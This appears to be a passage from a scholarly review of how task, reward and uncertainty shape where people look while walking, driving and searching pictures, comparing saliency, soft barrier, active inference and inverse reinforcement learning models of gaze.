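People can also look where they remember something being, even when it is no longer there. Sullivan and colleagues mention a virtual copying task in which the program secretly swapped pieces of the model. People sometimes looked for a piece in its old position.

### The virtual walkway

*Task and context determine where you look* (Rothkopf, Ballard and Hayhoe, 2007) reports an experiment in which people walked along a walkway in an immersive virtual environment with objects in their path. Their task was to walk into objects and pick them up, to avoid objects, or to pick up some and avoid others. The researchers tracked each person's body and gaze, then compared the fixations with those predicted by a saliency model and with randomly chosen locations.

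People looked mainly at the objects. Tatler and colleagues report that 15 per cent of fixations were on the background, while the saliency model predicted more than 70 per cent. The model's exact figure must depend on how the programmers drew the scenery, since the model would have predicted fewer fixations on a plainer background. A modern network trained on fixations would probably also give more weight to objects than a contrast model does.

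The other main result was that people fixated near the centre of an object when they intended to pick it up, and near its edge when they intended to avoid it. A better object detector would not explain this difference, because the object looked the same in both cases and so had the same saliency. The difference makes sense because a person trying to get past an obstacle needs to know where it ends. It was consistent enough for Rothkopf and colleagues to predict from the fixations which task a person was doing.

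A saliency model can correctly predict that people avoiding obstacles will look at the edges, but for the wrong reason. Edges have high contrast, so a researcher who recorded only people avoiding obstacles might have concluded that contrast was drawing their eyes. But the same people looked at the centres of objects they wanted, which contrast does not explain.

In the walkway experiment, the position of a person's fixation on an object indicated whether they wanted to reach or avoid it. This is encouraging for inferring reward, but the experimenters had decided which objects were good and bad, and they only had to tell a few known tasks apart. A look at the edge of an obstacle does not show how far the person would detour to avoid it.

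### Walking over rough ground

People walking outdoors choose their own route, and where they look depends on the ground. Bonnen, Matthis and colleagues (2021), in *Binocular vision and the control of foot placement during walking*, recorded eight people with normal binocular vision on a trail about a mile long. On pavement they mostly looked into the distance. On the roughest ground they looked down at about 45 degrees, towards where their feet would land two or three steps later. People take a step every 0.4 to 0.5 seconds, which leaves time for only two or three fixations per step.

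Walkers on rough ground look ahead by about a second and a half on average, or roughly three steps, but they seem to plan further ahead. Researchers combined recordings of gaze and body movements with a three-dimensional reconstruction of the terrain, then compared the paths people took with nearby alternatives. Over stretches of about five steps, the chosen paths had smaller changes in height. Rothkopf and Hayhoe conclude that walkers plan at least five steps ahead.

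The detours are better evidence than the comparison of heights, because a person who picked the flattest foothold at each step would also end up on a fairly flat path. Walkers took a longer way round when the direct path involved larger changes in height, and how far they would detour depended on their leg length. To plan such a route, they probably need to remember ground they looked at earlier or see some of it in peripheral vision.

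Bonnen and colleagues also had participants repeat the walk with a filter blurring one eye, which makes depth harder to judge. This shifted their gaze slightly towards nearer footholds on moderately rough ground, but made no difference on the roughest ground. When the researchers added four people with long-standing disorders of binocular vision, they found that those with poorer depth perception tended to look closer to their feet. These people may have been no more afraid of falling than anyone else, but they had less certain information about the same trail.

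### Running a saliency model on a head camera

The walkway experiment compared fixations with a saliency map of the scene. In *Task-related gaze control in human crowd navigation*, Hessels, van Doorn and colleagues (2020) explain that this test is hard to repeat with people in real surroundings. In their study, 11 participants wearing eye-tracking glasses walked round a set of corridors while 38 volunteers walked the other way. On the first round, participants only had to avoid collisions. On the second, they also had to press a button whenever they thought someone was making eye contact. On this second round, they looked more at heads and less at bodies, but they walked at about the same speed and still bumped into nobody. All participants did the rounds in the same order, so practice may have contributed to the change.

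Hessels and colleagues think it makes little sense to run a saliency model on the video from the glasses. The camera covered 82 degrees by 52, while the participants could see more than 160 degrees by 70, in better detail and contrast. A more fundamental problem is that people on the move choose what is in the picture by turning their heads and bodies, so they have already made much of the decision that the model is supposed to predict by the time it receives a frame. It is also unclear what a centre bias would mean, since the centre could be that of the video, the person's visual field or the corridor.

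Most fixations in the corridors were within 10 degrees to the left or right of the centre of the camera's view, a band that covers only a quarter of the picture's width. The walkers had already turned towards what they wanted to see, so a saliency map that favoured this band would score well without using anything in the picture.

The narrower question of which part of a given view the person looked at is still well defined. The walker's choice of view probably helps the model answer it, because someone who turns towards an object brings it into the frame, often near the middle, where even a poor model has a better chance of selecting it. It is therefore hard to attribute the saliency model's failure on the virtual walkway to the walkers' choice of view. The camera's limits don't explain the failure either, because in virtual reality the researchers have the image that the participant saw.

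When a saliency model predicts gaze well during a task, the result is harder to interpret than when it fails. *The Effect of Task on Visual Attention in Interactive Virtual Environments* reports that brightness contrast predicted fixations better when people were finding their way through virtual scenes than when they were searching or looking around freely. This is evidence that contrast can matter during action. But the people finding their way also looked more towards the middle of the view and deeper into the scene. If they turned towards openings and distant, well-lit places because they wanted to go there, contrast would predict their gaze without causing it.

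Replaying the video to someone else does not solve the problem. *Gaze Behavior in a Natural Environment with a Task-Relevant Distractor* describes a comparison of people walking outdoors with people watching videos of walking. The walkers looked more at the path and nearby objects, while the viewers looked more at lampposts, trees and distant buildings. A saliency model trained on the viewers would learn to predict the gaze of people who don't need to watch their step. Reconstructing the surroundings in three dimensions, as the researchers did on rough ground, works better because it lets them consider places the walker could have looked at but never brought into the frame.

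### What still catches the eye

People doing a task still have to notice things they did not expect. Land and colleagues saw the tea-maker look very rarely at things that were merely big or bright, but the kitchen was quiet, and they accept that someone coming in would have drawn the tea-maker's attention. Tatler and colleagues cite good evidence that sudden appearances and abrupt movements strongly attract attention. Itti and Koch's map does not show such changes because it measures contrast within a single image.

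Something moving at the edge of vision stands out to a person standing still, but when the person walks, the whole image moves, so movement alone cannot define surprise. Itti and Pierre Baldi therefore proposed a model that continually updates expectations of what each part of the image will look like, and measures surprise by how much a new frame changes them. The model works over fractions of a second, so it cannot account for someone noticing a new chair in a familiar room.

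Walkers do not always look even at a person heading straight for them. Hessels and colleagues describe a 2006 virtual-reality experiment by Jovancevic and colleagues in which some pedestrians briefly turned onto a collision course. Participants looked at these pedestrians more than at the others when they only had to avoid people, but not when they also had to follow someone walking ahead. In a later experiment with real pedestrians, participants learned within a few encounters who was likely to veer towards them. They then looked at those people sooner and for longer, often before any change of course.

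Conspicuous things may influence gaze most when the task demands little. For example, one of the tea-makers looked out of the window while waiting for the tap water to warm up.

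## How reward and uncertainty decide the next look

A driver who has to follow another car, hold a speed and stay in lane can look closely at only one thing at a time. To infer the driver's priorities from their gaze, a researcher needs a theory of how people divide their looks between tasks. In one influential theory, the next look depends on how much each task matters and how unsure the person has become about the information that task needs.

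### The Sprague and Ballard model

Sprague and Ballard, in *Eye Movements for Reward Maximization* (2003), built this theory into a program that controls a simulated walker. The walker moves along a pavement at 1.3 metres per second. Every 300 milliseconds it goes straight or turns 15 degrees left or right. It earns 2 units of reward for each piece of litter it picks up, 1 for each step it stays on the pavement, and 4 for each step it takes without hitting an obstacle.

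The program divides the job into three modules, which are subtasks with their own states and rewards. The litter module, for example, keeps track of only the distance and direction of the nearest piece of litter. Each module learns its own action values by trial and error, and the program chooses the action with the highest total:

Q(s, a) ≈ Q(litter) + Q(pavement) + Q(obstacles)

At each step, a look gives only one module a new measurement. The other two extrapolate from their earlier measurements using a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. The filter also calculates how uncertain each estimate is, and this uncertainty grows the longer a module goes without a look.

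A look earns no reward by itself, but it can lead to a better action. The program therefore calculates what each module stands to lose without one:

loss = expected reward if the walker knew this module's true state − expected reward if the walker acts on its present estimates

The next look goes to the module with the largest loss. Suppose the walker's estimates give a 30 per cent chance that an obstacle lies straight ahead. Going straight is worth 10 if the way is clear and 2 if it is blocked, while turning is worth 8 either way. Without a look, going straight has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, so the walker turns, which is worth 8. With a look, it could go straight when the way is clear and turn when it is blocked, which raises the expected value to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4. The loss from not looking is therefore 9.4 − 8 = 1.4.

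At even odds of an obstacle, the walker is less certain, but the loss is only 1 because turning is then better by a wide margin. If the walker would turn the same way wherever the litter might be, looking at it has no value, however uncertain its position. Likewise, a person may care a great deal about something without looking at it, because nothing they could see would change what they do.

Sprague and Ballard compared this rule with taking the modules in rotation and with picking one at random, in 500 simulated 20-second walks. Counting the reward from random actions as zero, their rule earned 3.6 per cent more than rotation. They estimate that over an hour's walk this difference is worth as much as avoiding 92 collisions. The advantage shrank when they blocked a third or two thirds of the looks. They suspect this is because the modules learned their action values with perfect information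 about their states, so the values become less accurate as looks become rarer.

The simulations show that the rule is useful for a walker with these rewards, but not that people follow it. Sprague and Ballard said that showing that would take experiments on people. Their model predicts only which module gets the next look, not where on an object the eye will land, so it cannot explain why people on the virtual walkway looked at the edges of obstacles and the centres of things they wanted.

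### The soft barrier model

Johnson, Sullivan and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting human visuomotor behaviour in a driving task*, simplified the rule and applied it to driving. They replaced the expected loss with two numbers for each module. The first, σ, is the driver's uncertainty about what the module needs to know, such as the distance to the car in front. The second, ρ, is a threshold for how much uncertainty the driver tolerates. A low threshold means a high priority, because it takes little uncertainty to exceed it. The model subtracts one from the other:

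ζᵢ = σᵢ − ρᵢ

The softmax then turns these differences into the probability that module i gets the next look:

P(look at i) = exp(ζᵢ) ÷ the sum of exp(ζⱼ) over all modules j

The barrier is "soft" because a module whose uncertainty passes its threshold becomes more likely to get the look, but not certain to.

*A soft barrier model for predicting human visuomotor behavior* (Johnson, Sullivan and colleagues, 2013), an earlier conference paper, explains how the uncertainty grows. For each module, the program keeps ten guesses at how far the true value has drifted since the last look. Each guess moves by a small random step 60 times a second, and σ is the typical size of the guesses (their root mean square). On average, σ doubles when the time since the last look quadruples. While a module controls the gaze, its guesses shrink towards zero. The program chooses a module about three times a second,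 and consecutive choices of the same module count as one long look.

Suppose a driver has the thresholds and uncertainties below. The differences for the lead car, the speedometer and the lane start at 0.8, 0 and −0.2. Their exponentials are 2.23, 1 and 0.82, which sum to 4.05, so the probability that the driver looks at the car is 2.23 ÷ 4.05, or about 0.55.

| Module | Threshold ρ | σ at first | Probability of the look | σ after a look at the car | Probability of the next look |
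|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead car | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Speedometer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 1.1 | 0.41 |
| Lane | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.31 |

After the driver looks at the car, the speedometer becomes the most likely next target, even though it has the lowest priority of the three, because the driver now knows where the car is and uncertainty about speed has risen above its threshold. Anyone who inferred the driver's priorities from this look alone would get them wrong.

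Raising all three thresholds by the same amount would leave the probabilities unchanged, so the model gives only relative priorities. A look at the car would be just as likely if its uncertainty were 1.0 and its threshold 0.2, so priority and uncertainty cannot be separated from looks alone. Because the model leaves out the value of actions, it can direct gaze to something uncertain that has no bearing on what the driver does next, which Sprague and Ballard's rule would not do.

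### Following a car and holding a speed

The data for the soft barrier model came from an experiment in *The role of uncertainty and reward on eye movements* (Sullivan, Johnson and colleagues, 2012), designed to test Sprague and Ballard's theory. Students sat in a stripped-down car cab with a steering wheel and pedals, wearing a virtual-reality headset with an eye tracker. They drove about two kilometres along a city road, with instructions to follow a red car at a distance of two car lengths and hold a speed of 40 miles per hour. The two tasks conflicted because the red car averaged about 38 miles per hour and kept varying its speed.

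The experimenters varied priority by telling the students which task mattered more. They varied uncertainty by adding noise to the accelerator signal in half of the drives. Every fifth of a second, the program changed the signal by a random amount, so the speed fluctuated by up to 18 kilometres per hour even when the driver held the pedal still. Each student drove in all four combinations of priority and noise.

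Drivers spent an average of 29 per cent of their time looking at the speedometer when speed had priority and 11 per cent when following did. When speed had priority, noise raised the share from 24 to 34 per cent, made each look about 160 milliseconds longer, and shortened the time between looks from 2.3 to 1.6 seconds. Noise had no reliable effect on the share when following had priority.

The noise moved the needle just as much when following had priority, but it drew no extra looks then, so the conspicuousness of a moving needle does not by itself explain the drivers' extra looks. The result is better evidence for the theory than an effect of priority alone would have been, since many theories predict that people look more at what they have been told is important.

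Other results fit the theory less well. The noise also made it harder to follow the red car. When following had priority, the typical variation in distance rose from 4.0 to 7.1 metres, yet drivers did not look at the car more. Sullivan and colleagues suggest that the speedometer showed the disturbance at once, while the distance changed only gradually. Drivers were also looking at the car 84 per cent of the time already, which left little room for an increase. The instructions changed gaze a great deal but driving very little. Average speed differed by less than half a kilometre per hour between the two priorities. If people look in order to act better, the extra looks at the speedometer should have kept their speed closer to the target. The researchers think the tasks may have been too easy for experienced drivers to depend on every look.

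The results come from 16 of the 34 students who took part. Ten others either could not finish all four drives because of motion sickness or gave poor eye-tracking data. The researchers excluded the remaining eight because they looked at the speedometer fewer than seven times in at least one drive. This was reasonable for a study of how people use a speedometer, but these eight completed the tasks, and may have judged their speed from how fast the scenery moved past. They show that a person can try to hold a speed while hardly looking at the speedometer. A model that infers priority from looks would wrongly assign no priority to speed for these drivers.

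### How well the soft barrier model fits the drivers

Johnson and colleagues ran their model on the same road, with one module each for following, speed and lane-keeping. They compared the durations of the model's looks with those of the drivers' looks using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions and is 0 when they are identical. Individual drivers diverged from the drivers as a group by 1.06 on average, and the model by 1.60. When they removed uncertainty from the model, so that priority alone determined the looks, its divergence rose to 4.43.

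The model therefore resembles the average driver nearly as well as a typical driver does, but this is a fit to known data rather than a prediction of new data. For the 2013 version, which had a divergence of 2.20, Johnson and colleagues searched a grid of settings for ones that reproduced the four conditions. They chose a speed threshold of 1 when speed had priority and 3 when following did, with a noise setting ten times as high in the noisy drives, and then scored the model on the same drivers.

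The version without uncertainty is also a weak comparison. Its priorities are fixed, so the probability of looking at the speedometer is the same whether the driver last checked it half a second or half a minute ago. Its poor score shows that the time since the last look matters. A simpler rule that makes a look more likely the longer the driver goes without one might do as well as the version with uncertainty.

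The model also reproduced the weaker effect of noise on the low-priority task, and the formula suggests why. Adding 0.5 to a module's uncertainty multiplies its odds of getting the next look by about 1.65, whatever its threshold. A module with a 25 per cent chance rises to 35 per cent, but one with a 5 per cent chance rises only to 8 per cent. Under the formula, noise therefore still has an effect when priority is low, but a small one that would be hard to detect with 16 drivers.

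Johnson and colleagues also compared their soft barrier model with Itti and Koch's saliency model and with a centre bias. They measured the share of looks each model allocated to the lead car, the speedometer and everything else. The soft barrier model's shares did not differ significantly from the drivers', while the other two allocated too few looks to the lead car and too many to everything else. The comparison confirms that contrast and position in the image don't explain where drivers look, but it favoured the soft barrier model. That model chose among three targets the researchers already knew to be relevant, whereas the saliency model had to select targets from the whole image.

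### Stepping on blurred targets

In the driving experiment, the extra looks had no clear benefit, but a study of walking connects gaze more closely to performance. In *Adaptive Gaze Strategies to Reduce Environmental Uncertainty During a Sequential Visuomotor Behaviour* (Domínguez-Zamora, Gunn and Marigold, 2018), 12 people crossed a dim room, stepping on three patches of light projected on the floor. The patches were bright in the middle and faded outwards, and more blur made the centre harder to locate. In one task, the walkers had to put the middle of the foot on the centre as accurately as they could. In the other, they could step anywhere on the patch.

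People spent 41.6 per cent more time looking at the most blurred targets than at the sharpest when accuracy mattered, and 19.3 per cent more when it didn't. Blurring also makes a target larger, but size had no effect on gaze in a pilot test with sharp targets of different sizes. Conspicuousness doesn't explain the result either, since the sharp targets were the brightest.

Longer looks generally went with more accurate steps. According to the statistical model, if people had looked at a blurred patch only as long as at a sharp one, they would have missed the centre of the first target by about 25 millimetres more, which is a lot compared with the usual error of about 40 millimetres. The researchers did not control how long people looked, so this is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if looking reduces uncertainty and so improves the step.

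Uncertainty had some effect here even when accuracy was unimportant, unlike in the driving experiment. This fits better with a model in which low priority weakens the effect of uncertainty than with one in which low priority removes it. The walkers still had to land on the patch, so its location always mattered somewhat.

A rule based only on uncertainty and a fixed priority does not explain the order in which people looked at the targets. When the three targets had different amounts of blur, in more than 75 per cent of trials people looked at them in the order they would step on them, wherever the most blurred one was. They needed the nearest target first. Sprague and Ballard's rule can explain this order, because uncertainty about a target does more harm when the step onto it is about to begin. The soft barrier model could explain it only if the thresholds changed with every step.

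### Scoring information and preference together

A more recent model puts the value of information and the value of outcomes on the same scale. Engström, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, came from the driverless-car company Waymo and two American universities, and included Leif Johnson of the soft barrier model. They used active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats both action and perception as ways of reducing a single quantity. In their model, the driver considers possible plans for the next four seconds and picks one with a low expected free energy, G:

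G(plan) = −(expected log P(observations)) − (expected change in beliefs)

Here P describes what the driver prefers to observe. A speed near the limit gets a high probability because the driver wants it, so the first bracket measures how well a plan should satisfy the driver's preferences. The second bracket measures how much the driver expects to learn, as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the beliefs before and after the new observations, so looking at something the driver already knows adds nothing to it.

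Suppose a driver is passing a stopped bus that may hide a pedestrian, and edging left would reveal whether anyone is there. The driver gives a preference of 0.5 to the middle of the lane and 0.35 to a position further left, so edging left lowers the log preference by log(0.5 ÷ 0.35), or about 0.36. If the driver thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a pedestrian, finding out is worth −0.2 × log 0.2 − 0.8 × log 0.8, or about 0.50. This is more than 0.36, so the driver edges left. If the chance is 5 per cent, finding out is worth only about 0.20, and the driver stays in the middle.

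In the researchers' own simulation of this scene, the driver slowed down and edged left, which revealed the empty space behind the bus about a second earlier than driving straight on. A driver who was wrongly certain that nobody was there didn't slow down or edge left.

Their other simulation is closer to the driving experiment. The simulated driver wants to look away from the road, for example to text, but becomes less certain of the car's position in the lane while looking away. Eventually the value of finding out exceeds the value of continuing to look away, and the driver glances back. When the researchers narrowed the lane from 3 metres to 2.5, the driver slowed down and looked away more often but for less time, much as people do when driving gets harder. How long the driver looked away depended on the wish to keep up speed as well as the wish to text. When speed was flexible, the driver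 slowed down to look away for longer.

These results match known patterns in human driving, but the researchers set the parameters by hand rather than fitting them to individual drivers. Most glances back at the road lasted exactly one 200-millisecond time step, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. The simulated driver also had no peripheral vision.

Active inference and Sprague and Ballard's theory disagree about information that makes no difference to action. Sprague and Ballard's theory gives it no value, while the formula for G values it as long as it changes the driver's beliefs. In *Control of gaze while walking* (2017), Tong, Zohar and Hayhoe had people walk along a path in a virtual room and made some of the floating objects around them move, so that their positions were less certain. The movement did not affect how often people looked at objects that were irrelevant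 to their task. This favours Sprague and Ballard, though a defender of active inference could reply that the walkers had no beliefs about those objects worth updating. That reply still relies on relevance, but uses it to choose what the model includes.

### Modules, priorities and unlabelled looks

All these models need someone to decide what the person is keeping track of. Sprague and Ballard chose three modules because they had designed the walker's task, and Johnson and colleagues knew what the drivers were doing because they had given them instructions. *Just-in-time*, a 2024 paper on gaze in natural behaviour, points out that most research on everyday tasks has studied those with a familiar script, such as making tea. It is unclear how gaze works without one. A driver in a strange town may also be looking for a street sign or a parking space. A model with no module for that search has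 to ignore those looks or attribute them to the wrong task.

Tong and colleagues found that the theory explained the main features of where people walked and looked, with effects of both priority and uncertainty, but several departures from it suggest that the modules affect one another. *A robotics-inspired scanpath model reveals the importance of uncertainty* (2025) avoids listing modules by calculating uncertainty from the moving scene itself. At first the model's estimates are uncertain for every conspicuous object it has not yet explored, and it makes large saccades towards these objects to reduce that uncertainty. But it is a model of exploring a scene, and does not specify what information someone would need from the scene to do a task.

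The experiments also changed priority only through instructions, and none measured the reward. Sullivan and colleagues chose instructions because paying drivers for each success would have been unlike ordinary driving, but they accept that this leaves the size of the reward unknown. Domínguez-Zamora and colleagues gave their walkers no reward or feedback, so they had to assume that people find accurate steps rewarding in themselves. The thresholds in the soft barrier model don't measure reward either. A fall from 3 to 1 means that the driver tolerates less uncertainty about speed, but it doesn't mean that holding the speed has become three times as rewarding, and it doesn't show whether the driver is pleased by success or afraid of failure. Johnson and colleagues note that their formula can be used in reverse to infer the most likely priorities and uncertainties from recorded looks, but in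 2014 they had not yet developed this.

People also differ in how they get their information. *When knowing the activity is not enough to predict gaze* (Ghiani, Amelink and colleagues, 2024) reports that some people look at the steps of a staircase much more than others. Those who rarely look presumably want to avoid a fall just as much, but they apparently rely on peripheral vision, on the steps being evenly spaced and on feeling the edges with their feet. Hessels and colleagues add that a theory of this kind predicts how the overall pattern of gaze changes with reward and uncertainty, but may not predict individual gaze shifts.

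The driving data also have no separate count of looks that served to keep the car in its lane. The software in Sullivan and colleagues' experiment could label looks at the speedometer, the lead car and other traffic, but it put everything else, including the road, buildings and pedestrians, into a single category called "other", which Johnson and colleagues mostly set aside. A driver looking at the lead car can usually see the lane as well. As a result, nobody can check the lane module, a third of the model, against what the drivers did.

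## Predicting visual search by learning a reward from fixations

The soft barrier model requires someone to list a driver's tasks in advance. When a person searches a picture for a named object, the experimenter has set the only task. Researchers have used this simpler situation to try to learn from recorded fixations how much reward each look brings.

### Search as a series of decisions

Suppose a person has to find a computer mouse in a photograph of an office. The state is what the person has seen so far, with sharp detail around each past fixation and a blurred impression of the rest. The action is the next fixation, which makes another patch sharp. Inverse reinforcement learning treats the people whose eye movements were recorded as experts and learns a reward that explains their choices of where to look.

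Mathe and Sminchisescu, in *Action from Still Image Dataset and Inverse Optimal Control*, took this approach in 2013. They recorded 12 people looking at 9,157 photographs of people reading, phoning, riding horses and so on. Eight viewers had to name the actions, and four had to say which of eight things, such as trees or furniture, were in the background. Only 44 per cent of the second group's fixations fell on the areas that interested the first group, so the researchers learned a separate reward for each task. In their model, the probability of a scanpath grows exponentially with its total reward:

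P(scanpath) ∝ exp(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

Each r is the reward for one saccade. It depends on the visual features at the current fixation and on which of 1,000 typical saccades comes next. Training adjusts the rewards until each combination of features and saccade occurs as often, on average, in the model's scanpaths as in people's. The method is called maximum entropy IRL because the model's scanpaths are otherwise as random as possible. On the action task, the model reproduced more than twice as many of people's shifts between areas of interest as Itti and Koch's model did, but people matched one another much better than the model matched them.

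### A reward for looking like a person

*Predicting Goal-directed Attention Control Using Inverse-Reinforcement Learning* (Zelinsky, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses a newer method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains two neural networks against each other. The policy produces scanpaths, and the discriminator estimates D(s, a), the probability that a person, rather than the policy, chose fixation a in state s.

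In each round of training, the policy first produces scanpaths for a batch of pictures. The program breaks these into pairs of a state and an action, and takes the same number of pairs from the recordings of people. It then adjusts the discriminator to make this sum as large as possible:

average of log D(s, a) over people's pairs + average of log(1 − D(s, a)) over the policy's pairs

The sum is large when D is near 1 for people's choices and near 0 for the policy's. The discriminator's output then supplies the reward:

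r(s, a) = log D(s, a)

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more of this reward over the whole scanpath, with a bonus for staying unpredictable. The cycle then repeats, and as the policy's scanpaths become more like people's, the discriminator has to rely on subtler differences.

Suppose people searching for the mouse look first at the keyboard 60 per cent of the time, at the monitor 30 per cent and at the window 10 per cent. An untrained policy looks at each a third of the time. If p is people's share of looks at a place and q is the policy's, the sum is largest when

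D = p ÷ (p + q)

This gives 0.64 for the keyboard and 0.23 for the window, so the rewards are −0.44 and −1.47. The policy learns to look at the keyboard more often and at the window less.

Zelinsky and colleagues trained their model on 16,184 fixations by 53 people searching for a microwave or a clock. They tested it on 60 new people in 40 kitchen scenes that contained both objects. Half looked for the microwave and half for the clock, so contrast could not explain any difference between the groups. The model predicted where and in what order people looked about as well as the differences between people allowed. It was slightly less likely than people to find the target within six saccades.

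### COCO-Search18

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Goal-directed Human Attention Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to 18 kinds of target, including forks, cars and toilets. They published their gaze recordings as COCO-Search18, which became a standard test for models of search. Ten students each searched 6,202 photographs and pressed a button to say whether the target was there. Half of the photographs contained the target, and the rest contained at least two related objects, such as an oven and a sink when the target was a microwave, so that people could not answer from the type of scene alone.

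The students made 299,037 fixations. For their model, Yang and colleagues used only the pictures that contained the target. They also dropped trials with a wrong answer and all fixations after the person had found the target, which left 100,232 fixations from successful searches.

The model's state consists mainly of belief maps. An image-recognition network divides the picture into 20 rows of 32 cells and estimates how likely each cell is to contain each of 80 categories of object and 54 categories of background, such as wall or pavement. It does this once for the original picture, giving sharp maps H, and once for a blurred copy, giving maps L. The search begins with the blurred maps, and each fixation replaces part of them:

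B₀ = L

Bₜ₊₁ = M × H + (1 − M) × Bₜ

M is 1 in a circle around the fixation and 0 elsewhere. If the blurred picture gives a cell a 30 per cent chance of containing the mouse and the sharp picture gives it 90 per cent, the belief is 30 per cent until the circle covers that cell and 90 per cent from then on. Zelinsky and colleagues, whose model also accumulates sharp views, acknowledge that people do not retain detail like this.

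The policy takes the belief maps and the name of the target, and chooses one of the 640 cells for the next fixation. Yang and colleagues compared it with several alternatives. An object detector, trained without human fixations, chose the location where the target was most likely to be. Another network learned a fixed map of where people look. Two more learned to copy people's next fixation directly, with no reward. One of these had the same belief maps and structure as the policy, while the other learned how to update its maps.

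The table gives two of their scores. The scanpath ratio is the straight-line distance from the starting point to the target, divided by the distance the eye travelled, so efficient searches score close to 1. The Sequence Score turns scanpaths into strings, with a letter for each region, and measures how well a predicted string matches a person's.

| Predictor | Scanpath ratio | Sequence Score |
|---|---|---|
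| People | 0.862 | 0.490 |
| Reward model | 0.826 | 0.422 |
| Object detector | 0.687 | 0.414 |
| Copying network, same belief maps | 0.706 | 0.409 |
| Fixed map of fixations | 0.545 | 0.342 |
| Copying network, learned updates | 0.406 | 0.324 |
| A person's scanpath from another picture | – | 0.295 |

The reward model ranked first on all but one of the researchers' measures, but its lead in Sequence Score was small. On a scale where a scanpath from the wrong picture scores 0 per cent and one from another person scores 100 per cent, the reward model scored 65 per cent and the object detector scored 61 per cent. Most of the model's resemblance to people on this measure therefore comes from moving towards the target, which requires no knowledge of human gaze.

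The model's advantage in efficiency is larger. The fairest comparison is with the copying network that uses the same belief maps, which has a scanpath ratio of 0.706, compared with 0.826 for the model. The copying network learned only from situations that people had reached, so it had no examples to follow once it made a mistake. GAIL also trains the policy on its own scanpaths, including bad ones.

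The comparison with the object detector may make the reward model look better than it is. The photographs in COCO-Search18 come from COCO, a large collection commonly used to train image-recognition networks. The network behind the belief maps was trained on COCO, so its training data probably included many of the test pictures with the objects labelled, whereas the detector was not trained on them. *Cost-Efficient Multi-Scale Fovea for Semantic-Based Visual Search Attention* (2026) describes retraining such networks without the search pictures to prevent this leak.

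Yang and colleagues also tested which inputs the model needed. Removing the DeepGaze II saliency map lowered the Sequence Score only from 0.422 to 0.419. Removing the map of the target lowered it to 0.338, and removing the maps of all other objects lowered it to 0.331. Saliency therefore added almost nothing when the model had the object maps, and the maps of the other objects were about as important as the map of the target.

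A model trained on nine of the students predicted the tenth about as well as a model trained on the tenth student's own scanpaths. This is convenient for prediction, but the learned reward therefore shows little about how people differ. The individual models had only a ninth as much data, though, so they may have missed personal differences.

### Watching crashes

*MEDIRL* (Baee, Pakdamanian and colleagues, 2021) applies maximum entropy IRL to driving videos, using a neural network to calculate the reward. The network's inputs include brake lights, lane markings, the car in front, distances and the driver's speed. The researchers also labelled each video as lane-keeping, merging or braking. They collected new data from 20 people who sat at a steering wheel and watched 21 dash-cam videos, each ending in a rear-end collision.

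MEDIRL did better than five earlier models on most measures. On the crash videos, adding the driving-task label to an otherwise similar set of inputs raised the correlation between predicted and actual gaze from 0.33 to 0.70. But every version of MEDIRL tested learned a reward, so the results do not show whether learning a reward helped.

The choice of data also affects what the reward means. Baee and colleagues excluded training sequences in which more than 40 per cent of the gaze went to things they considered irrelevant, such as trees and advertisements. Their reward therefore partly reflects their own view of where a driver should look. The people watching the crash videos also could not brake or steer, so where they looked could not help them avoid the collision.

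### Models without a reward

Most newer models of search learn to predict fixations directly, without a reward. Gazeformer (2023) uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, to predict all the fixations of a scanpath at once. HAT (2024), also a transformer, predicts one fixation at a time and keeps a memory of the earlier ones. ScanDiff (2025) is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a scanpath.

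In *Learned but Not Read*, Guo, Du and colleagues (2026) retrained these models and Yang and colleagues' model on the same COCO-Search18 pictures, all of which contain the target. They also tested their own transformer, which predicts a probability map for each fixation and averages the positions on it, giving extra weight to the most probable ones. The table gives two of their measures. ScanMatch compares the order of fixations (higher is better), and the Kullback–Leibler divergence compares maps of where the model and people looked (lower is better).

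| Predictor | Learns a reward? | ScanMatch | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the picture | No | 0.246 | 17.94 |
| ScanDiff, adapted | No | 0.364 | 6.90 |
| Yang and colleagues' model | Yes | 0.409 | 8.17 |
| Gazeformer | No | 0.416 | 12.98 |
| HAT, adapted | No | 0.515 | 9.40 |
| Guo and colleagues' model | No | 0.519 | 9.68 |
| Other people | – | 0.539 | 6.79 |

The two models with the best ScanMatch scores use no reward, and their scores are close to the agreement between people. Guo and colleagues designed part of their method after seeing results on these test images, so their narrow lead over HAT is weak evidence that their method is better. They also replaced the parts of HAT and ScanDiff that process the image, so the original versions might score differently.

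The older reward model does better on the divergence, beating both leaders. A model that always gives the same scanpath for a picture scores badly on this measure because one scanpath misses much of the variety among people. ScanDiff has the best divergence of any model but the worst ScanMatch apart from the picture-centre baseline. Neither of the reward model's scores suggests that a reward is necessary, since on each measure a model without one beats it.

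The version of DeepGaze3.5-VL that Agrawal and colleagues trained for search has no reward either. They added the target's name to the model's text input and trained the model to predict the next fixation. When the target was present, the model gained 4.23 bits per fixation over the centre bias, compared with 3.03 for HAT. A gain of 4.23 bits means that the model typically gave the fixated place about 19 times the probability that the centre bias did. The model also predicted fixations about as well for kinds of target it had not been trained on, whereas a model with a fixed list of 18 targets cannot make predictions for targets outside that list.

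When the target was absent, the gain fell to 2.29 bits, compared with 1.68 for HAT. A model of free viewing gained 2.15 bits on the same kind of pictures. Agrawal and colleagues infer that people who cannot find the target fall back on scanning that resembles free viewing. But the two kinds of scanning could be equally predictable even if people look at different places in each.

*Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats the attention weights inside Qwen, a vision-language model, as a map of which parts of a picture the model is using. On pictures without the target, the map for free viewing had an average correlation of 0.42 with people's free-viewing fixations but only 0.29 with their search fixations. This suggests that searching for something affects where people look even when it isn't there.

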